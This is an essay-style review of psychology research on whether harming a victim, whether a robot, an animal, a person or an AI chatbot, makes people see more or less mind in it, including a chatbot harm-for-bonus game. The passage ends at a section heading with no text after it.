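Some ratings of George had little room to fall. The lowest average for pain in the experiments by Wieringa and colleagues was 1.34, for the unharmed robot without emotions. The lowest possible answer was 1 and every other answer was at least one point higher, so at least 66% of these participants chose the lowest answer. They could not have given a lower rating even if the stabbing would have made them more certain that George feels nothing.

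The same arithmetic applies at the top of the scale. If readers gave an ordinary woman an average of 6.8, at least 80% of them must have chosen 7, so a story that made them more aware of her feelings could hardly raise the average.

An invented example shows how this could produce the pattern that Ward and colleagues found. Suppose that harm makes half of all readers want to rate any victim one point higher, and the other half one point lower. If everyone would otherwise give a robot 1, the lowest rating, half now give it 2 and the rest stay at 1, so the average rises to 1.5. If everyone would otherwise give a woman 7, the highest rating, the average falls to 6.5. If everyone would otherwise give a cow 4, the average stays at 4. Readers react to all three victims in the same way, but harm seems to make them see more mind in the robot and less in the woman.

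Uncertainty could have a similar effect. A disturbing or unusual story might make people less sure of their answers and so less willing to choose the ends of the scale. Ratings of robots would then rise and ratings of people would fall, even if nobody's view of the victim had changed.

These flaws are possible but not demonstrated. Even so, comparing victims at opposite ends of the scale is a poor way to test whether the starting level of mind changes people's reactions. Victims near the middle are more informative because their ratings can rise or fall.

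### Victims in the middle of the scale

Meat-eaters rate the minds of cows and sheep a little above the midpoint of the scale, and slightly lower when they read about slaughter. A ceiling effect can't explain the drop, because the ratings had plenty of room to rise. The drop fits the idea that harm reduces the mind people see in victims they already thought had one.

But the starting level can't fully explain the results for animals. If it did, vegetarians would have lowered their ratings at least as much as meat-eaters, because they started with higher ones, but they didn't.

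De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on hazardous work tested another victim whose starting level of mind is near the middle. Participants watched a realistic video of an imagined humanlike robot introducing itself. Some then read that such robots work in radioactive mines, where the damage leads to an early death. Others read that the robots eventually wear out, and a control group read neither. The 519 participants rated, from 0 to 100, whether the robot would understand that it was being harmed, would grasp the significance of its own wear and tear, and could contemplate its existence.

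The average was 47.21 in the control group and 48.58 for robots that wore out naturally, but only 40.05 for robots in the mines. The drop from the control group to the mines was significant but small (d = 0.25). Natural deterioration didn't lower the average, so the mention of death can't explain the drop. Moral concern fell more, from 51.14 in the control group to 35.32 in the mines.

This shows that harm can go with lower ratings of a robot's mind when the robot's starting level of mind is near the middle. But participants may not have been denying the robots' minds. They might have inferred that a company would build mining robots without much awareness of danger, because robots that dreaded the work would be less useful. The questions were also about understanding harm rather than feeling pain.

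The table lists these victims in order of starting rating. It includes the overall mind ratings from both experiments with George and averages the ratings for the taser and flower pictures. The humanlike robot's ratings are converted from the 100-point scale.

| Victim | Starting rating (1 to 7) | Change with harm |
|---|---|---|
| George without emotions, second experiment | 2.00 | +0.17 |
| Robotic avatar | 2.13 | +0.22 |
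| George without emotions, first experiment | 2.51 | 0.00 |
| George with emotions, second experiment | 3.58 | -0.19 |
| George with emotions, first experiment | 3.82 | -0.06 |
| Perfectly humanlike robot | 3.83 | -0.43 |
| Human avatar | 4.12 | +0.78 |
| Cow or sheep, original meat-eaters | 4.30 | -0.22 |
| Cow or sheep, vegetarians | 5.06 | +0.01 |

In the top rows of the table, the robots with the least mind gained a little or stayed the same, and those with more mind lost some, which seems to support Ward and colleagues. However, none of the changes for George was clearly different from zero. The human avatar also doesn't fit the pattern, because it started at about the same level as the cows and the humanlike robot, but its rating rose while theirs fell.

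The ratings are not strictly comparable, because each study measured a different set of capacities. A rating of 4 for a cow's hunger, sight and planning doesn't mean the same as a rating of 4 for an avatar's personality and emotions. Even so, it is hard to find a threshold that fits all of these results. The victims differ in other ways that could matter more, such as whether the harm is visible and whether the rater has a stake in it.

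### Where people place present AI systems

Applying Ward and colleagues' account to AI requires knowing how much mind people see in AI systems before any harm. The broadest survey, by Ladak and colleagues, covered 26 entities, including fourteen real AI systems such as chatbots, voice assistants, robots and a self-driving car. They scored experience by averaging the answers to two questions, one about physical or emotional pain and one about pleasure.

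On the 100-point scale, a plate scored 3.64 for experience and an adult human 96.93. The AI systems ranged from 4.86 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 16.87 for Jennie, a robotic companion puppy. ChatGPT's score did not differ significantly from those of a rock or a hard drive. Jennie scored far below the ant, the lowest-scoring animal. On a 7-point scale, the AI systems' scores would range from about 1.3 to 2.0, near the minimum.

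People see considerably more agency in AI. Scores ranged from 21.85 for Jennie to 39.42 for Cicero, Meta's program for playing the strategy game Diplomacy. People may also treat an AI system as a wrongdoer. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of harm involving AI, and 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself.

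Ward and colleagues contrast conscious victims with unconscious ones, which suggests that the victim's starting level of experience is what counts. If so, present AI systems are clearly on the mindless side. If agency also counts, some of them are closer to the middle.

Average ratings also don't show how much people disagree about a chatbot's mind. Ladak and colleagues cite a survey in which 10% of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences, and 20% believed this of at least some existing AI. For these people, a chatbot's starting level of mind may be well above the minimum.

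The ratings can change quite easily. Ladak and colleagues describe a study in which people saw more agency and more experience in ChatGPT after reading its answers to three prompts. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed that describing AI differently can be enough to change the ratings. They assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or a video under five minutes long that presented large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated the models on 40 mental capacities.

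People who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacity to the models than the other groups did. The videos about machines and tools did not change these ratings. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people. The first ratings date from November 2024, so both sets predate the AI systems of 2026, and people may see more mind in AI now.

Greater ability might raise the ratings only partway, however. De Freitas and colleagues told participants that the imagined robot was mentally indistinguishable from a human, yet the control group still rated its understanding of harm slightly below the midpoint on average. In their other experiments, people denied such robots human qualities because the robots weren't biological.

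### If people come to see more mind in AI

If the starting level decides the direction, the effect of harming an AI system should change as people see more mind in it. The simplest version of this idea is a straight line:

change in perceived mind = *k* × (*T* - *m*)

Here *m* is the starting rating, *T* is the threshold where the effect changes direction, and *k* is a positive number that sets the effect's strength. Nobody has measured *T* or *k*. With invented values of *T* = 4 and *k* = 0.1, harm would raise the rating of a robot vacuum cleaner rated 1.3 by 0.27 points and that of a robotic puppy rated 2.0 by 0.20. It would have no effect on an AI system rated 4 and would lower the rating of one rated 6 by 0.20.

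If the harm-made mind effect changes, it should therefore weaken before it reverses. Harm should already add slightly less to the mind people see in lifelike companion robots than in vacuum cleaners, and the effect should be smaller in people who have just watched a video about AI companions than in people who have watched one about machines. These differences would be tiny because all present AI systems are near the same end of the scale. Among people who already believe a chatbot is sentient, harm could lower the mind they see in it, which would make the average effect harder to detect.

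This also implies that harm alone could never make people see a full mind in an AI system. Each incident would raise the system's rating toward the threshold, but above that point further harm would lower it. Only something else, such as new abilities or a different way of presenting the system, could raise the rating further.

Floor and ceiling effects matter because they could also fit the formula. If disturbing stories merely made people avoid the ends of the scale, the changes would follow the same line, with *T* near the midpoint. So finding this pattern in ratings of AI would not be enough to show that people had started to dehumanize it.

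An entity can lose some perceived mind and still be seen as having a lot of it. In the example, the AI system that starts at 6 is still rated 5.8 after the harm, while the vacuum cleaner rises only to 1.57. Even if harm began to lower the mind people see in AI, they could still see far more in a harmed system than they see in any AI system today.

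## Whether it matters who does the harm and who gains

When meat-eaters and vegetarians read the same description of slaughter, only the meat-eaters lowered their ratings of the animal's mind. This suggests another way to reconcile the conflicting findings. People who harm a victim or gain from the harm may see less mind in the victim because they need to justify what was done, while observers without that need can sympathize and see more.

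This explanation and Ward and colleagues' account lead to different predictions in some cases. Suppose someone earns money by wrecking a robot they consider mindless. If the starting level of mind determines the direction of the change, this person should see more mind in the robot afterwards, as a reader of the story about George does. If the perceiver's stake determines it, they should see less or stay convinced it has none.

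### Comparing the main experiments

The table shows who the victim was in the main experiments, what part the participants had in the harm, and what happened to the victim's perceived mind.

| Experiment | Victim | Perceiver's part | Harm | Perceived mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, meat-eaters | Cow or sheep | Beneficiary | Slaughter for food | Fell |
| Bastian and colleagues, vegetarians | Cow or sheep | Observer | Slaughter for food | No change |
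| Bratanova and colleagues | Tree kangaroo | Observer | Death, then eaten by local people | Capacity to suffer fell |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Humanlike robot | Beneficiary in a loose sense | Dangerous work | Fell |
| *The Harm-Made Mind*, first four experiments | Vegetative patient, robot or corpse | Observer | Starving, stabbing or violation | Rose |
| *The Harm-Made Mind*, fifth experiment | Conscious woman | Observer | Abuse by her boss | Fell |
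| Wieringa and colleagues | Robot | Observer | Stabbing | Pain rose, overall mind did not change |
| Küster and Swiderska | Human or robotic avatar | Observer | Burn of unknown cause | Rose |

The experiments on meat and those on mindless victims differ in almost every column of the table. They differ in the victim, the perceiver's stake and the kind of harm. Slaughter is legal and ordinary, while the acts in Ward and colleagues' stories were bizarre and cruel. No experiment in the table varied both the victim's starting level of mind and the perceiver's stake, so none isolates either explanation.

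The beneficiaries all saw less mind in the victim, as the stake explanation predicts. But two groups of observers did too. The Americans who read about tree kangaroos gained nothing from anyone eating them, and the readers of Sharon's story gained nothing from her abuse. So harm can lower perceived mind even in people who have no stake in it.

The explanation also depends partly on how much mind people saw in the entity to begin with. The vegetarians already thought a cow could suffer, which may be why their ratings didn't rise. Both explanations can apply, since the perceiver's stake could determine whether someone wants to deny a mind, while the starting level limits how far their ratings can fall or rise.

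None of these participants harmed the victim themselves. They also had no clear stake in harm to a victim they thought mindless, and experiments in which people harm an AI for money could fill that gap.

### Being close to torture

In *Torture and judgments of guilt*, Gray and Wegner (2010) kept the victim and the harm the same and changed only how participants were involved. They analyzed the responses of 82 people who heard a woman undergo a mild form of torture. She was working with the researchers, but participants thought she was another volunteer.

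Participants learned that Carol had rolled an eight-sided die with nobody watching and reported an 8, which earned her $5.50 and her partner nothing, so she might have cheated. The experimenter supposedly had her hold a hand in ice water for 80 seconds to put her under stress. Some participants heard her whimper and others heard her bear it calmly, but she never confessed.

Participants in the close role met Carol briefly and then listened from a nearby room, somewhat like prison staff. Those in the distant role never met her and heard a recording of a past session, as if on the radio. Everyone then rated her guilt from 1 to 5.

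| Participant's role | Carol bears it calmly | Carol whimpers |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 2.43 | 3.10 |
| Distant | 2.83 | 2.35 |

When Carol seemed to suffer more, people close to the torture thought her guiltier, while distant listeners thought her more innocent. Gray and Wegner attribute the first result to dissonance, since believing that Carol deserved the pain makes involvement less troubling. They attribute the second to moral typecasting, since people see victims as less capable of wrongdoing.

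This is fairly good evidence that involvement can reverse how people respond to the same suffering. But the roles differed in more than complicity, since people in the close role had met Carol and believed her pain was happening at that moment. They also didn't put her hand in the water or gain from it, so they were only slightly closer to being perpetrators than the listeners.

The result is about guilt rather than perceived mind, and the two may even move in opposite directions here. To think that Carol cheated, participants have to see her as able to scheme and lie. Those in the close role may therefore have justified her suffering by seeing more agency in her. Meat-eaters can't justify a cow's suffering this way, because a cow is hard to blame for anything.

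### Harm by one's own group

People can also feel implicated in harm that their country or ethnic group committed, even if they took no part in it themselves. Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006), in *Not quite human*, studied whether this affects the emotions people see in the victims. They measured infrahumanization, which is seeing less of the emotions people consider uniquely human in another group. These include hope and remorse, but not fear and joy, which people think other animals share.

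In one of three studies, participants read about the deaths of many aliens. Humans were responsible in one version but not in the other. Participants then rated how much the aliens felt each of 59 emotions. Those who read that humans were responsible attributed uniquely human emotions to the aliens less strongly. The pattern was broadly the same in the other two studies, in which British participants rated Indigenous Australians and Americans of European descent rated Native Americans.

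Knowing that many members of the other group had died led participants to see that group as less human only if they also saw their own group as responsible. This fits the stake explanation well. Castano and Giner-Sorolla suggest that infrahumanization helps people regain their composure when something threatens their view of themselves. Collective guilt also increased but was unrelated to infrahumanization, so people may feel guilty about what their group did, and even support reparations, while still seeing the victims as less human.

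Čehajić, Brown and González (2009), in *What do I Care?*, found signs that reminding people of their own group's responsibility for harm had two opposing effects on their empathy for the victims. The reminder increased empathy by making people accept that responsibility, but reduced it by lowering the uniquely human emotions they saw in the victims. In one of the two experiments, the participants were Serbian teenagers and the victims were Bosnian Muslims.

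These results are weaker than their influence suggests. Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025), in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, point out that the crucial test in *Not quite human* only approached significance in the first study (p < .06), although it was significant in the second. In the two experiments by Čehajić and colleagues, the corresponding p-values were .08 and .83. The researchers nevertheless made narrower comparisons and reported the ones that fit their prediction.

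Brennan and colleagues then ran three preregistered studies, each with 252 UK residents. In the first, participants read a text about Lagos, Nigeria. Two versions described how climate change harms the city's residents, one stressing the responsibility of UK residents and the other blaming multinational oil companies. A third described life in Lagos without mentioning harm. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much residents of Lagos typically feel each of sixteen emotions.

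| Emotions | No harm mentioned | Oil companies responsible | UK residents responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniquely human, positive | 64.8 | 50.7 | 53.9 |
| Uniquely human, negative | 34.1 | 44.8 | 43.6 |
| Shared with animals, positive | 64.3 | 48.9 | 52.4 |
| Shared with animals, negative | 43.1 | 67.7 | 67.7 |

Participants thought that harmed people felt more negative emotions and fewer positive ones, whoever was responsible. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions that described harm on any of the four kinds of emotion. Participants felt more responsible when they read that UK residents were to blame (63.2 versus 44.2), so the text had at least part of its intended effect.

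The second study was about textile workers in the supply chains of cheap clothing. Blaming consumers instead of company bosses also did not reduce the emotions that participants attributed to these workers. This is the closest human parallel to the meat experiments, because many British shoppers benefit from the workers' conditions without meeting them. The third study returned to Lagos with 64 emotions, in case the earlier 16 were too few to detect the effect, and again found no difference.

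Together, these studies make it unlikely that responsibility for harm generally leads people to see fewer human emotions in the victims. They don't rule out the effect for killing, because buying a cheap shirt or driving a car may cause harm too indirectly to threaten people's view of themselves. Brennan and colleagues accept that responses to genocide and colonial violence might differ.

Their results also suggest another explanation for the ratings of George. Averaged over the four kinds of emotion, the ratings of people in Lagos were 51.6 without harm, 53.0 when oil companies were responsible and 54.4 when UK residents were. The average hardly changed because ratings of negative emotions rose while ratings of positive ones fell. If readers of the stabbing story became more willing to see pain in George and less willing to see joy, his overall score could also stay the same without anyone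 denying him a mind to justify anything.

The comparison is imperfect because Wieringa and colleagues asked whether George can feel an emotion, while Brennan and colleagues asked how much people typically feel it. A person can be fully capable of joy but have little to be joyful about. The same ambiguity affects the studies of aliens and colonized peoples, since participants may have thought that the survivors of a massacre had less reason to hope.

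### Observers who rejected the victim

Even innocent bystanders with no stake in the harm sometimes think less of a victim, as an experiment by Lerner and Simmons found. In it, 72 female students watched a ten-minute videotape of another young woman, actually an actress, who tried to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and appeared to receive painful electric shocks for her mistakes. Most of the students thought they were watching a live broadcast.

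The students then rated the victim on fifteen scales, such as likable to unlikable. The researchers subtracted the rating each student had given herself earlier, so a negative score means the student thought the victim less attractive as a person than herself. The students' beliefs about the victim's fate varied.

| What the students believed | Average score |
|---|---|
| They had voted to pay her instead of shocking her, and the vote had succeeded | -5.07 |
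| Her suffering was over | -12.85 |
| They had voted on what would happen next but did not know the result | -25.18 |
| She would get more shocks | -25.78 |
| She had agreed to the shocks for the students' sake | -34.00 |

Students who expected the victim to get more shocks rated her much lower than those who knew she would get money instead. They also rated her lower than students who thought her suffering was over, but that difference was not statistically reliable. Later accounts of the experiment often omit that caveat. The review *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020), for example, reports the difference as a finding.

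Lerner and Simmons explain the results by people's belief in a just world, where people generally get what they deserve. They argue that people need this belief because there would be little point in working toward a goal if rewards and misfortunes came at random. An innocent person's suffering threatens the belief. Observers can protect it by helping the victim or by finding something the victim did wrong. If they can do neither, they may decide that the victim is a bad person.

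This theory can explain why voting to help the victim was not enough to keep students from rejecting her. According to Lerner and Simmons, dissonance theory implied that students who had acted on her behalf would have no need to reject her. But those who didn't know the result of the vote rated her as low as those who expected more shocks. Their ratings depended on whether the injustice would be put right.

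The lowest ratings are more ambiguous. They came from the version in which the victim first refused to take part, then gave in because the students would otherwise get no course credit for watching. Lerner and Simmons argue that the suffering of such a generous person is an especially serious threat to the belief in a just world. But the students also benefited, since she suffered so that they could get credit, so the stake explanation fits these ratings too.

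Even the other students may have felt somewhat complicit, since they sat in on a study that hurt someone and nobody tried to stop it. Their written comments suggest they had to choose between blaming the situation and rejecting the victim. Those who criticized the experiment rated her at -5.16 on average, and those who wrote something positive about it rated her at -24.35. Readers of the story about George can blame the caretaker instead.

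The students rated attractiveness, not mind. In principle, denying the victim's mind would also protect the belief in a just world, since harming something that can't suffer isn't unjust. That could help explain why observers thought Sharon was less capable of feeling pain, but nobody has shown that this belief caused the drop.

Later research suggests that observers reject victims only under some conditions. Dawtry and colleagues combined 55 experiments with 5,947 participants and found a small average effect (d = 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27). The effect was much larger when the suffering seemed to happen in front of participants than when it was presented in written stories or other more distant ways. If moderate publication bias favored studies that found rejection, correcting for it would reduce the average to about 0.04.

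Older experiments tended to be more vivid, so attitudes to victims might instead have changed since the 1960s. Dawtry and colleagues ran two new experiments to check, and a more emotionally powerful presentation again made participants judge an innocent victim more harshly. In contrast, *Virtuous victims* (Jordan and Kouchaki, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 9,676 participants, in which people often saw victims of wrongdoing as more moral than others who had behaved in the same way.

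The effect of vividness matters for the harm-made mind because Ward and colleagues used written stories. According to just-world theory, a vivid scene makes people quickly reject the victim, while a written story gives them time to respond with the sympathy they think they should show. The two-speed explanation for George's ratings has the opposite order, with the denial of mind coming later. Both could be true, since just-world theory is about a victim's character and the two-speed explanation is about its mind. But observers might respond less generously to a robot attacked in front of them than to one attacked in a story.

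### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

People who do harm also have different motives, which give them different reasons to see or deny a mind in their victims. A farmer who sends cattle to slaughter wants meat to sell and would get the same price if the animals felt nothing, while a person who takes revenge wants the victim to suffer.

In experiments published in 2017, Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found that dehumanizing victims made people more willing to harm them for gain but no more willing to harm them as punishment. In *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, their own account in Behavioral Scientist, they give the example of shooting someone to steal their money, where the victim's feelings are an obstacle that dehumanization removes. People who think a victim deserves to suffer, however, need the victim to be able to think and feel, because otherwise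 the punishment would be pointless.

These experiments show how seeing less mind in someone affects people's willingness to hurt them, not how hurting someone affects the mind people see in them. But they also show that denying a victim's mind would be useful to people who harm for gain, which is an assumption of the dissonance argument. And they suggest that the stake explanation is too broad, because people who punish also have something to justify, but denying that the victim can feel would undermine their justification.

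The experiments also add to the concern that correlations like those in the survey of animals may arise because the mind people see in an entity affects their willingness to harm it.

*Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* (2023) is partly consistent with Rai and colleagues. It reports that leading people to see more experience in animals made them less willing to harm the animals for gain, and that this effect was distinct from the effect of seeing more agency. The evidence is mostly for an indirect effect through changes in perceived experience, and the confidence intervals for the total effects included zero.

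Katrina Fincher and colleagues objected that Rai and colleagues had defined dehumanization too narrowly. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) answered that their critics did not dispute the findings and that a precise definition was an advantage. For questions about perceived mind, the narrow definition is more useful. A broad measure could count a torturer as dehumanizing a prisoner by calling him a rat, even if the torturer is still fully aware that the prisoner feels pain.

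The motive of the person doing the harm seems to matter less to observers. The nurse starved Ann for money and the caretaker stabbed George out of envy, yet readers saw more mind in both victims. This makes sense if a motive matters mainly because it gives people something to justify, since readers don't need to defend the nurse's greed or the caretaker's envy.

### Telling mind denial from dislike

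Several of these studies depend on measures of dehumanization, which some psychologists think mostly detect dislike. They argue that nearly all the traits researchers use to represent humanity are flattering, so someone who says that a criminal is not refined, rational or warm may be denying his humanity, or may just be saying that he is a bad person.

Brennan, Enock and Over (2024), in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, ran six preregistered studies to test an earlier finding by Bastian and others that people who saw fewer human traits in criminals wanted harsher punishment for them. They found the same pattern in the first two studies, which had 100 participants each.

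They then added traits that people consider just as human but undesirable, such as arrogance, bitterness and spite. If denying humanity leads to harsher punishment, people who saw more of these traits in a criminal should have been more lenient. They were harsher. In the last two studies, the researchers described criminals with different traits and asked 136 people per study how much they agreed with granting parole, from 0 to 100. In the study that compared human traits with traits shared with animals, the results were:

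| Traits | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Uniquely human | 78.0 | 27.9 |
| Shared with animals | 77.6 | 49.8 |

Participants were least willing to release criminals who had undesirable human traits, so being seen as fully human did not protect people whose human traits were bad.

Defenders of dehumanization research reply that dehumanizing a group is different from disliking it. An article by Heterodox Academy, an organization that promotes diversity of opinion in universities, notes that a person can dislike a group without denying its members' humanity. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which dehumanization predicted aggression and discrimination even after accounting for prejudice, although its own study of children found no dehumanization. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive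 Justice* (2013), which Brennan and colleagues re-examined, also found that dehumanization was still linked to punishment after accounting for moral outrage. Brennan and colleagues correctly answer that such an adjustment can't correct for a questionnaire that lists only desirable human traits.

However, their studies were about punishment, which Rai and colleagues had found to be the one kind of harm that dehumanization does not encourage. The studies don't show whether dehumanization makes people more willing to harm for gain.

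The criticism also applies less to ratings of basic mental capacities than to ratings of character. Saying that a sheep can feel pain and fear doesn't flatter it, and meat-eaters have no obvious reason to dislike an animal more because it is going to an abattoir. Items in the same questionnaires about planning and self-control are more open to the criticism, because these capacities are admirable and people may attribute less of them to a victim they have come to look down on. A drop in only these ratings could therefore reflect contempt, but dislike would not so easily explain a drop in perceived pain, like the one in Sharon's ratings.

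## Which effect to expect toward AI systems

People who use AI systems usually benefit from them, for example by saving time or being entertained. That makes them more like meat-eaters than like the readers of the story about George, since those readers gained nothing from the stabbing. But most people see far less mind in a chatbot than in a cow, which makes the chatbot more like George. The research on meat-eaters therefore suggests that harming an AI would lower the mind people see in it, while the research on George suggests that harm would raise it. Researchers have only begun to study people who benefit from harming an AI.

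### Harming a chatbot for five cents

The closest test so far is the AI Harm Game, which Lucius Caviola, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, developed with Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis. In the version described in *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans interacted with OpenAI's GPT-4o over three rounds. In each round they could harm the AI for a small bonus. It vividly simulated suffering if they harmed it and expressed gratitude if they spared it. On average they harmed it in 1.4 of the three rounds, and became less willing to do so in later rounds.

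Caviola gave more details in an interview for a podcast on machine consciousness, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*. The bonus was five cents a round. The researchers had the AI claim throughout the study that it was conscious and could suffer. They told participants that it would simulate suffering, and that experts couldn't rule out that it would really suffer. As a precaution, and without telling participants, they instructed the AI not to experience true suffering.

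Participants rated the AI's capacity to suffer at the beginning and end of the study. Most chose zero or very close to it both times, although the ratings rose very slightly. An earlier version, *Reluctance to Harm AI*, had a similar result. Its 394 participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, harmed the AI in an average of 1.8 of the three rounds, and most still doubted that AIs can feel anything after reading its pleas.

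The two main explanations predict different effects when a person profits from harming something they consider mindless, and the game comes close to this case. The slight rise in the ratings better fits the explanation that the direction of the effect depends on the starting level of mind than the explanation that it depends on the perceiver's stake. However, the AI kept claiming to be conscious, which alone could have raised the ratings. Sparing the AI might also have contributed, since Tanibe and colleagues found that imagining helping a robot can raise its perceived capacity for pleasure.

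The game is also poorly suited to detecting mind denial, because ratings that start near zero can hardly fall, and participants who are sure that the AI feels nothing have no reason to feel uncomfortable about harming it. It would be a good test, however, for participants who did think they were causing pain. Like the one dollar in Festinger's experiment, the five-cent bonus is too small to justify what they did, so they would have had a strong reason to change their view of the AI.

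### People who chose to harm it

Participants chose whether to harm the AI, so a difference in ratings between those who harmed it and those who spared it may reflect existing differences between the two groups rather than the effect of harm. Women and older people were more reluctant to harm the AI, while people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing.

The link with psychopathy is a particular problem because people who score high on it tend to see less experience in others. They may have seen less mind in the AI before the game started, and this could have made them more willing to harm it for gain.

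For example, suppose half of the participants first rate the AI's capacity to suffer at 0 out of 100, the other half rate it at 20, and only those who rated it at 0 harm it. Even if the game changes nobody's view, the people who harmed the AI will still rate it 20 points lower than those who spared it. It would look as though harming the AI had led them to deny its mind.

Comparing changes in each person's rating would remove this difference, but others would remain. A person whose first rating is 0 can't give a lower one later. People who harmed the AI also read its pleas, while people who spared it read its thanks, and either could affect how much mind they see in it. Caviola reports the slight rise for all participants together, so it could have come from either group.

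Caviola reports that larger bonuses made people more willing to harm the AI. Researchers could therefore randomly assign people to a small or a large bonus and compare their ratings of the AI afterwards. Random assignment would prevent personality differences from distorting the comparison. But a large bonus is also a better excuse, so it might increase harm while reducing the dissonance each person feels about it.

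### Reluctance without belief in suffering

Participants gave up the bonus about half the time, although most were nearly certain that the AI couldn't suffer. When asked why, they usually said that harming it still seemed wrong, or that they didn't want to be the type of person who does that.

The researchers suspected that people might simply dislike reading the pleas, so they ran another condition that differed only in telling participants that someone had written the AI's messages before the study began. These participants were completely willing to press the button and much less likely to feel that they had interacted with "someone". To hold back, people therefore needed to feel that something was responding to what they did, not just to read an upsetting text.

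This suggests that people can treat an AI as if someone were there while denying on a questionnaire that it can suffer. The two-speed explanation allows for this, because a quick impression of a victim could still affect people's choices after they have had time to remember that the AI is a machine. But the feeling of interacting with someone differs from perceiving a capacity for pain. A person may have that feeling when playing chess online against an opponent that turns out to be a program.

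Calum Chace, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested that having to choose may have changed participants' minds about whether the AI was conscious. The ratings barely changed, so this is unlikely to be the main reason for their reluctance.

Mind denial does not easily explain the decline in harm over the three rounds either. If people had excused the first harm by deciding that the AI felt nothing, the second should have been easier. Perhaps the pleas made some of them more concerned. Others may have pressed the button once out of curiosity and then lost interest.

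### Condemning abuse and taking part in it

Keijsers and colleagues tested the reverse effect by changing how much mind people saw in a robot, then measuring how they judged and treated it. In a pilot study with 51 people, those who read that the robot could think and feel rated its mental capacities at 2.64 on a 5-point scale, compared with 1.90 among those who read that it only appeared to.

In the first experiment, 193 people read one of these descriptions and then a story in which someone mistreated the robot, such as by insulting it or switching it off after it had asked to stay in sleep mode. People who had read that the robot had a mind condemned the mistreatment slightly more (3.27 versus 2.96 on a 7-point scale, p = .035).

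The second experiment used Vector, a real robot with animated eyes that is small enough to hold in one hand. Before meeting it, the 67 participants read either that it had a mind or that it didn't. They then spent ten minutes trying out commands and actions, including calling it a bad robot, turning it upside down and shaking it violently. Those who had read that it had a mind again condemned mistreatment more (3.98 against 3.57 on a 5-point scale, p = .042).

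Participants also chose one of four reviews for the laboratory to display next to Vector at an open day. All four were positive, but two were condescending, and one of those called Vector "just a silly little robot". Telling participants that Vector had a mind did not significantly affect whether they chose a condescending review. In an unplanned analysis, participants who chose a condescending review condemned mistreatment more than the others did.

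This experiment is limited evidence about cruelty. It was small, so it could have missed a modest effect. Choosing a condescending review is also very mild mistreatment, and some participants may have meant it fondly, since the other condescending review described Vector as "adorable". But the finding resembles that of Tanibe and colleagues, whose participants also became more concerned about a robot's rights without becoming more reluctant to hit it.

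The experiment doesn't show whether shaking Vector changed how much mind people saw in it. The researchers asked every participant to shake the robot, so there was no comparison group that left it alone, and they measured condemnation rather than perceived mind.

Keijsers and colleagues also point out that people who bully robots may need to see a mind in them, since there is little satisfaction in humiliating something that can't feel humiliation. They cite interviews with children who had abused a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Most of the children saw it as humanlike, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings. The interviews don't show how much mind the children saw in the robot before they attacked it, but they give reason to doubt that all abusers deny their victim a mind. People who punish someone similarly want to believe that the punishment can hurt.

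### Visible abuse and routine use

A man who kicks a robot in the street is an obvious wrongdoer, the robot may be visibly damaged, and passers-by may stop to film. An office worker who has a chatbot rewrite forty emails clearly benefits, but causes no visible injury and doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong.

Many people would deny that the office worker is harming anything, but the possibility worries some researchers. Caviola and the philosopher Brad Saad surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, which they defined as computer systems with subjective experience. Some of the experts thought that future systems of this kind might suffer from boring or frustrating tasks, or during training that involves rewards and punishments. However, how such use affects perceived mind depends on whether the users themselves think they might be doing harm.

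The table shows what each position implies for people who watch abuse, people who use AI routinely, and people who build or sell it.

| Position | Watching visible abuse | Routine use | Building or selling AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind denial | No change, since observers have nothing to justify | Less mind, but only if users suspect harm | Less mind, if builders suspect harm |
| Harm-made mind | More mind, especially more capacity for pain | No change, since nobody seems to do wrong | No change unless someone's conduct seems wrong |
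| Both at once | More capacity for pain, with little change in overall mind | No change until the harm becomes noticeable | Opposing changes once the harm becomes noticeable |

The experiments on George support a small rise in perceived pain after visible abuse, but not a rise in overall mind. The person kicking the robot could react differently from onlookers, but a video of one attacker can reach thousands of viewers. If such videos affect public opinion, they should therefore do so mainly through observers, who have no stake in the harm.

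An example from the podcast shows how quickly people can identify a wrongdoer. Will Millership, the other host, described an artwork in which a language model connected to a screen produced text in a loop about its existence and its fear of its battery running out. Commenters on Reddit found it disturbing and called the artist sick. Their comments show moral disapproval, not a belief that the program was afraid, but dyadic completion starts from such disapproval.

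Videos of real attacks on robots might affect people differently from written stories. Vivid footage could make observers reject the robot, as it can with human victims, but a visible injury also looks painful, which could lead observers to see more mind in the robot.

Routine use of AI is the opposite case, because nearly everyone involved benefits from it. Meat-eaters are in a similar position, and most of them don't see the slaughter either, but they know an animal died, so researchers can remind them of it. A reminder can work only if people already accept that the harm occurs, and most AI users don't.

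When asked, though, people can imagine ways to wrong a machine. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021), 442 Americans watched a robot introduce itself and then described how humans might treat robots well or badly. Their examples of bad treatment included damaging a robot's body and corrupting it by interfering with its information. Because these were answers to a direct question, they don't show that people have such thoughts while using a chatbot, but they suggest that a campaign against mistreating AI could make some users wonder whether they were mistreating it themselves.

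### Whether regular users see less mind

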